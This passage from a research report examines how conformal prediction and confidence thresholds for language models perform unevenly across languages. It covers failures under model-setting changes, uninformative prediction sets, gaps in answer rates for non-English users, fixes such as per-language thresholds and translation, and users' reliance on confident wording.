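In the smaller language experiment, Llama-3-8B answered trivia and school mathematics questions, and the researchers set a threshold to flag a chosen share of its false answers. Ordinary calibration and the similarity method both flagged about that share on average, but the similarity method stayed closer to it as the mixture of questions changed. The experiment used only two groups of questions, both in English, and the calibration set contained examples of each.

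### When no calibration question resembles the new language

Neither repair works for a language unlike everything in the calibration set. Wang and colleagues' method assumes that every test mixture consists of known groups. If Wolof is not among them, the classifier still has to divide its probability among the known groups, much as the speech probes assigned most unseen languages to Thai. A Wolof question might then get the threshold for French. The other repair, choosing the most similar calibration examples, doesn't help if none of them is similar to the question.

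With weighted conformal prediction, the outcome depends on the weight of the infinite score. Suppose there are 100 English calibration questions, each with a weight of 0.01, and a new Wolof question with a weight of 100. In the original method, the infinite score has 100 / 101, or 99%, of the total weight. Because this is far more than the 10% that α allows, the set contains every answer, which keeps the guarantee but makes the set useless.

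Lin and colleagues give the infinite score the largest calibration weight, which here is only 0.01. Its share of the total weight is 0.01 / 1.01, the same as if every weight were 1. The English threshold therefore applies to Wolof unchanged, and coverage can be as poor as with no correction. Low calibration weights make the method more cautious only if they are also uneven, although Lin and colleagues write that it becomes more cautious when all the weights are low. If one English question had a weight of 5 and the other 99 had 0.01, the infinite score would have 45% of the total weight, and every set would again contain all the answers.

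A developer without labels in Wolof therefore gets either complete sets or an unreliable promise.

### Changing the model's settings after calibration

The guarantee can also fail when the language and the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, examined quantisation and temperature, two settings that companies often change after calibration. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature, as in temperature scaling, makes the model's probabilities sharper or flatter.

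Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one's score is 2 lower than the other's. The right answer gets a probability of 0.27 at a temperature of 2, but only 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. A threshold of 0.9, calibrated at the higher temperature, includes answers with a probability of at least 0.10, so lowering the temperature to 0.5 without recalibrating would remove the right answer from the prediction set.

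The audit covered eight open models of up to about 7 billion parameters, four English datasets and 12 combinations of three levels of precision and four temperatures. The models then ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. With a target of 90%, average coverage over the models was:

| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
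|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 (topics) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On a fourth dataset, about commands for mobile phones, coverage fell by only a few points on average. A mismatch does not always lower coverage. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B had 90.8% coverage with matching settings and an average of 94.6% with mismatched ones.

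Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either setting alone is enough to cause the problem. The published averages don't establish this for quantisation, because the 11 other settings also include temperature changes. The largest losses occurred at low temperature, which fits the example above.

Calibrating under every setting and using the highest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases, but usually produced larger prediction sets. If a team knows the new settings, it can more simply rerun the same labelled questions and recompute the threshold. This takes no new labels, which matters in languages where a team has only 100 or 200. But the provider of a commercial model may not tell the team when the settings change, so the team would have to repeat the calibration regularly to notice.

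### Valid sets that carry little information

Prediction sets can meet the coverage guarantee and still rule out few answers. When the audit used matching settings, coverage on MMLU-Pro was correct, but the sets contained about seven of up to ten options on average. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, in which the model's scores are random noise and the sets are random selections of answers, just large enough to reach the promised coverage.

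Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, came close to this extreme with two models of 7 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 and Jais, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Arabic. Coverage was within 0.6 points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of probability. At a target of 90%, after temperature scaling, the results were:

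| Model and language | Accuracy | Average share of options in a set | Sets with every option | Sets with one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 56% | 63% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 40% | 5% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 55% | 1% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 67% | 0.2% |

Randomly chosen sets would have to include 90% of the options to reach 90% coverage, so Jais's sets in Arabic were hardly better than random. Jais was well calibrated after temperature scaling, with an ECE of only 0.042, and its sets reached the target coverage, but they were almost no help in choosing an answer.

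Small sets also need caution. When Qwen2.5's set contained a single option, that option was right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. Both figures can fall below 90% because the guarantee applies to sets of all sizes together, and sets that include every option always contain the right answer.

The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to language. Set size was closely related to accuracy, with larger sets where accuracy was lower. In Grimbly's study, models answered 35% of the African-language exam questions correctly, so conformal sets for those questions would probably contain most of the four options.

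### What set size reveals about missing knowledge

A large prediction set shows only that several answers had similar scores, so it isn't necessarily a sign of epistemic uncertainty. At a 90% target, the fair coin and the yes-or-no question in Wolof would probably each get a set with both possible answers.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the underlying classifiers, which output a single distribution and so can't express epistemic uncertainty. It proposes starting from a *credal set*, a set of possible distributions. But its guarantee requires calibration data with the true probability of each label, which few datasets provide.

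Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, show that the difference in set size between full and split conformal prediction is connected to epistemic uncertainty. The split version holds back a calibration set, while the full version retrains the model with the new question included, once for each possible answer. Part of the difference in set size reflects how easily the model can learn each possible answer, and this part vanishes as the model gets stronger or the data grow. Retraining a large language model for every option of every question is impractical, so they directly estimate how easily the model can learn each answer. In many of their tests, this estimate performed on par with the best existing methods.

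## What happens when one confidence threshold serves every language?

Many systems use a simpler rule than conformal prediction. They act on the model's top answer if its confidence reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, and otherwise defer to a person. This rule has been easier to apply since September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released Jev, a decision model that gives each option a probability that software can compare directly with a threshold. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the model as very fast and very cheap. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity now offer similar models. A developer can write one question in English, choose one threshold, and use both for speakers of every language.

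### The same requests in 51 languages

Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested whether using one confidence threshold treats languages equally. They used 1,000 requests from MASSIVE, a set of English voice-assistant commands with human translations into 50 other languages. Three commercial models chose the user's intent from 59 options, such as setting an alarm. The question and options were always in English, and the threshold was 0.9. Before sending the first request, the researchers fixed the sample, models, threshold and main measure in a written plan, so they could not choose these afterwards to get a striking result.

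For one request, "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would answer the English speaker and send the other two to a person.

The main measure, the paired gap, uses only requests that a model answered correctly in both English and the other language. If there are 600 of these, and 450 clear the threshold in English but only 300 in Swahili, the gap is 25 points. The results were:

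| Measure | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired gap, average of 50 languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Accuracy, English / Swahili | 78% / 66% | 88% / 71% | 88% / 71% |
| Answer rate, English / Swahili | 59% / 36% | 75% / 41% | 78% / 48% |
| Lowest answer rate | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Selective error, English / Swahili | 5.1% / 5.8% | 3.6% / 5.2% | 3.6% / 4.0% |
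| Correct but deferred, English / Swahili | 22% / 32% | 16% / 33% | 13% / 24% |

The gap favoured English in all 150 combinations of model and language, ranging from about 2 points to 39 points for Tamil on Microsoft's model. But among answers that cleared the threshold, the error rate was at most 8.2% in any language, so a team that monitored only errors would see little reason for concern.

The bottom row of the table follows from the others:

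share correct but deferred = accuracy − answer rate × (1 − selective error)

Multiplying the share of requests that the system handles by itself by its accuracy on them gives the share of all requests that it handles correctly without a person. Subtracting this from overall accuracy leaves the correct answers that went to a person. For gpt-6-luna, these are 78% − 59% × 0.949 = 22% of requests in English and 66% − 36% × 0.942 = 32% in Swahili, although the model had fewer correct answers in Swahili.

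Whether selective error is low also depends on the task. When gpt-6-luna judged whether one sentence follows from another, the same threshold gave a selective error of 11% in English and 29% in Urdu. Urdu speakers also got fewer automatic answers than English speakers.

### Good calibration with worse service

On gpt-6-luna, the answer rate was up to 32 percentage points lower in other languages than in English, but Yao and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between English and any other language. ECE was 0.040 in English and between 0.022 and 0.057 in the others, though their test could have missed differences of a few hundredths. On the second model, ECE was detectably higher than in English in one language, while the answer rate was detectably lower in 44. On the third, ECE was detectably higher in six languages and the answer rate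 detectably lower in 47.

A calibrated model has lower average confidence in a language where it is less accurate, so a single threshold can make it answer fewer requests in that language. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and 100 in Swahili. In English, it gives 80 answers a confidence of 0.95, of which 76 are right, and 20 answers a confidence of 0.5, of which 10 are right. In Swahili, it gives 40 answers a confidence of 0.95, of which 38 are right, and 60 answers a confidence of 0.6, of which 36 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated in both languages. At a threshold of 0.9, selective error is 5% in both, but the system handles 80% of English requests and only 40% of Swahili ones. It defers 10 correct answers in English and 36 in Swahili.

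The Swahili confidence scores in this example are well calibrated. The system cannot identify which 36 of the 60 uncertain answers are right, and accepting them all would make 26% of its Swahili answers wrong. Even so, Swahili speakers have to wait for a human reviewer more often. Yao and colleagues did not measure how long these waits are or how well the reviewers do.

### Comparisons that make the gap fairer

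Some of the gap in answer rates is due to lower accuracy outside English. To adjust for this, Yao and colleagues calculated the answer rate each language would have if 75% of its answers were correct:

adjusted answer rate = 0.75 × share of correct answers handled + 0.25 × share of wrong answers handled

After the adjustment for accuracy, English's answer rate was still 8.5, 9.0 and 6.9 points above the average language's on the three models. Before it, the lead was about 11, 14 and 11 points, based on the published answer rates, so lower accuracy accounts for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the difference. But as with Grimbly's exam questions, matching accuracy does not make the requests equally hard, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that confidence is a worse signal outside English.

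Translation could also explain the gap, since every non-English request in MASSIVE is a translation and may sound unnatural. Yao and colleagues therefore used 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, with English versions by human translators. The gap was larger, at 25.0 to 33.4 points, even though English was now the translation. At most 40 requests per language are enough to establish the direction of the gap for the languages as a group, but not to rank them.

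The instructions were in English, so mixing languages within a request might also have lowered confidence. When other language models translated the instructions and options into each user's language, the gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points on gpt-6-luna but changed by less than three points on the other two models. With translated instructions, gpt-6-luna's answer rate fell from 56% to 27% in Japanese and rose from 39% to 49% in Amharic. Its accuracy in Japanese stayed at 84%, so the instructions alone can change confidence substantially.

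A smaller gap is not necessarily better. An open classifier fine-tuned on MASSIVE in all 51 languages had a paired gap of only 1.8 points. It handled 91% of the English requests, but its selective error reached 13.9% in Khmer. Another open model, Laya, handled 71% to 83% of the sentence-pair questions in every language, with a selective error of up to 34%. Its answer rates were fairly equal across languages because it was overconfident in all of them.

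### A separate threshold for each language

Developers can set a lower threshold for languages in which a model is underconfident and a higher one for languages in which it makes more mistakes. For example, Amazon Lex, a service for building chatbots, already lets developers set the threshold separately for each language version of a bot, according to AWS's *API BotLocaleImportSpecification*.

Setting a separate threshold for each language can equalise error rates, but English requests are still answered more often. Yao and colleagues used half of the MASSIVE requests to find the lowest threshold in each language that kept selective error within 5%, then tested those thresholds on the other half. gpt-6-luna answered 57.8% of requests in English and an average of 40.5% in the other languages. The figures were 81.1% and 63.1% for Microsoft's model, and 86.7% and 67.8% for Perplexity's. English's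 lead of 17 to 19 points is larger than it was with a shared threshold of 0.9, because the shared threshold allowed somewhat more errors in many other languages than in English.

A threshold chosen this way is also unreliable in any one language. Selective error on the test half averaged close to 5%, but it exceeded 5% in about half of the cases, as expected when the threshold is set right at the limit.

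A certified threshold offers more protection. The procedure starts at 0.99 and works downward. At each threshold, it calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true selective error were 5%. It accepts the threshold if this probability is at most 10% and stops at the first failure. With no errors at all, 45 answers above the threshold are enough, because 0.95^45 is just under 0.10. Any error raises the number required, and answers below the threshold don't count, so the total number of labels is much higher. The share of cases in which the procedure could certify a threshold was:

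| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

If the procedure certifies nothing, the system defers every request. Under this rule, with 500 labels per language, Perplexity's model handled 78% of English requests and an average of 46% in the other languages. gpt-6-luna did worst, probably because its selective error was already about 5% at a threshold of 0.9, which makes it hard to show that the error is below 5%.

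The result also depends on where the procedure starts. When it started at 1.00 instead of 0.99, it certified nothing for Microsoft's and Perplexity's models, because neither ever gave a probability of exactly 1, so the first test had no answers to count.

Certification takes more labels than Vangala and Vangala recommend for conformal prediction. It needs them because it must limit errors among the answers the system gives, rather than among all requests, and must do so with 90% confidence.

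Yao and colleagues also tried Vangala and Vangala's method on gpt-6-luna, letting the system act only when a conformal set contained one option. Calibrating each language separately brought every language to the target coverage, but it widened English's lead over the lowest language from 30 to 51 points. The share of Swahili requests with a single-option set fell from 27% to 7%. Part of this came from rounding, because gpt-6-luna reports probabilities to two decimals. In most languages the threshold admitted every option with a probability of 0.01 or more, so a set had one option only if all the others rounded to zero. With a different conformal score, the lead grew only from 30 to 35 points.

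### Translating the request first

Instead of changing the threshold, a developer can change what the model reads. Yao and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, translate all the non-English requests into English before the decision models saw them:

| English's advantage, in points | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired gap at 0.9, original requests | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
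| Paired gap at 0.9, translated | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Lead in answer rate at 5% selective error, original | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Lead in answer rate at 5% selective error, translated | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

At a threshold of 0.9, translation nearly closed the gap in answer rates. gpt-6-luna's answer rate in Swahili rose from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English, but its selective error in Swahili also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%. A translator can turn a misunderstood request into clear English, which leaves no sign of the mistake in the decision model's input. This may be why English kept a substantial lead when every language had to meet the same 5% error target. For gpt-6-luna, the improvement from translation at that target was too small to distinguish from chance.

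The MASSIVE requests were originally written in English, so translating them back might just recover the original. About 18% of the translations matched the original apart from punctuation and capitals, but leaving these out barely changed the result. The African requests provide better evidence because they were never in English. Across five languages, translating them into English raised gpt-6-luna's answer rate from 60% to 78% and its accuracy from 84% to 89%.

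The quality of the translator matters. Fadli and colleagues used an open model with 600 million parameters to translate regional languages of Indonesia into Indonesian before giving the text to Jev. Accuracy fell in 6 of 13 comparisons, but in Buginese, where Jev was weakest, it rose by 11.7 points even though the translations were poor. A team should therefore test translation separately in each language. Unlike separate thresholds, translation doesn't necessarily require the system to identify the language, since Yao and colleagues never specified the source language to the translator.

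### Consulting the model in several languages

Other researchers have tried to detect a model's errors by using its responses in other languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question, review its answer in each of three related languages, and then use the reviews to decide whether the answer was true. The model abstained if it decided the answer was not true. This takes five responses per question instead of one.

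Each method's score is how often it chose correctly between answering and abstaining. On exam questions in seven South Asian languages, GPT-4 averaged 0.613 with reviews in the language of the question, 0.617 with reviews in English, 0.631 with reviews in randomly chosen languages and 0.678 with reviews in related languages. The average was 0.785 in languages with more text. Reviews in related languages contradicted each other more often, and the abstention decisions were most accurate in those cases.

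The score can mislead, since a model that is wrong on 70% of questions gets 0.70 by never answering. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, but one finding may still hold for newer ones. The model often abstained on a question in one language but not in another. When it abstained on a question in at least one of three related languages, it abstained in at least two of them 74.5% of the time. For three unrelated languages, the figure was 48.1%. Deciding in English whether to answer a question in Tamil could therefore miss many cases in which the model should abstain.

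Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, used agreement between languages instead. The method works much like self-consistency, except that the answers come from different translations of the question:

1. Translate the question into six other languages and have the model answer each version.
2. Translate the answers back and pick the one most similar to the rest.
3. Use its average similarity to the other answers as confidence, giving extra weight to close matches.
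4. Abstain if this confidence is below a threshold.

Duwal reports gains over the best ordinary result of 71.2% in Bengali, 20.1% in Swahili and 15.5% in English, but losses of 24.6% in Yoruba and 11.6% in Japanese. Duwal attributes the Yoruba loss to poor translation.

The gains are probably overstated. The new score adds up correct answers and withheld wrong answers as a share of all questions, then multiplies that share by the answer rate. The ordinary score counts only correct answers. The best model in Bengali answered 24.5% of questions correctly, for an ordinary score of 0.245. If it withheld a random quarter of its answers, it would score about 0.28 on the new measure, with no ability to tell which answers were wrong. Some ordinary scores in Bengali were as low as 5.5%, far below the 25% that guessing should give, so the automatic marking may have missed correct answers. The method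 is a reasonable idea, but 200 questions per language is a small sample and it still needs a fair test.

### When users judge confidence from the wording

A threshold works only if software checks the model's confidence. In an ordinary chat, users decide for themselves whether to trust an answer, partly by how it sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how often this could mislead users.

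They first asked three models to include an expression of certainty or doubt in their answers to exam questions. Then they recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. These participants saw hard geography questions in that language and in English, each with the beginning of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. For GPT-4o, the results were:

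| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers people relied on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues use the product to estimate how often a person would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain. For Llama 3.1 8B, which made more mistakes, the estimate ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. The exact percentages are uncertain because the estimate assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and it combines error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions. However, people relied on strongly worded answers more than half the time in every language.

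More cautious wording did not solve the problem in Japanese. GPT-4o used hedges such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more often than in English. But the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is normal in polite Japanese. A developer who translates "I think" word for word into Japanese may therefore convey less doubt than intended.

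The reliance experiment included only languages with plenty of training text. The risk could be much higher in languages with less, given the confidently worded wrong answers that Krause and colleagues found in Hindi.
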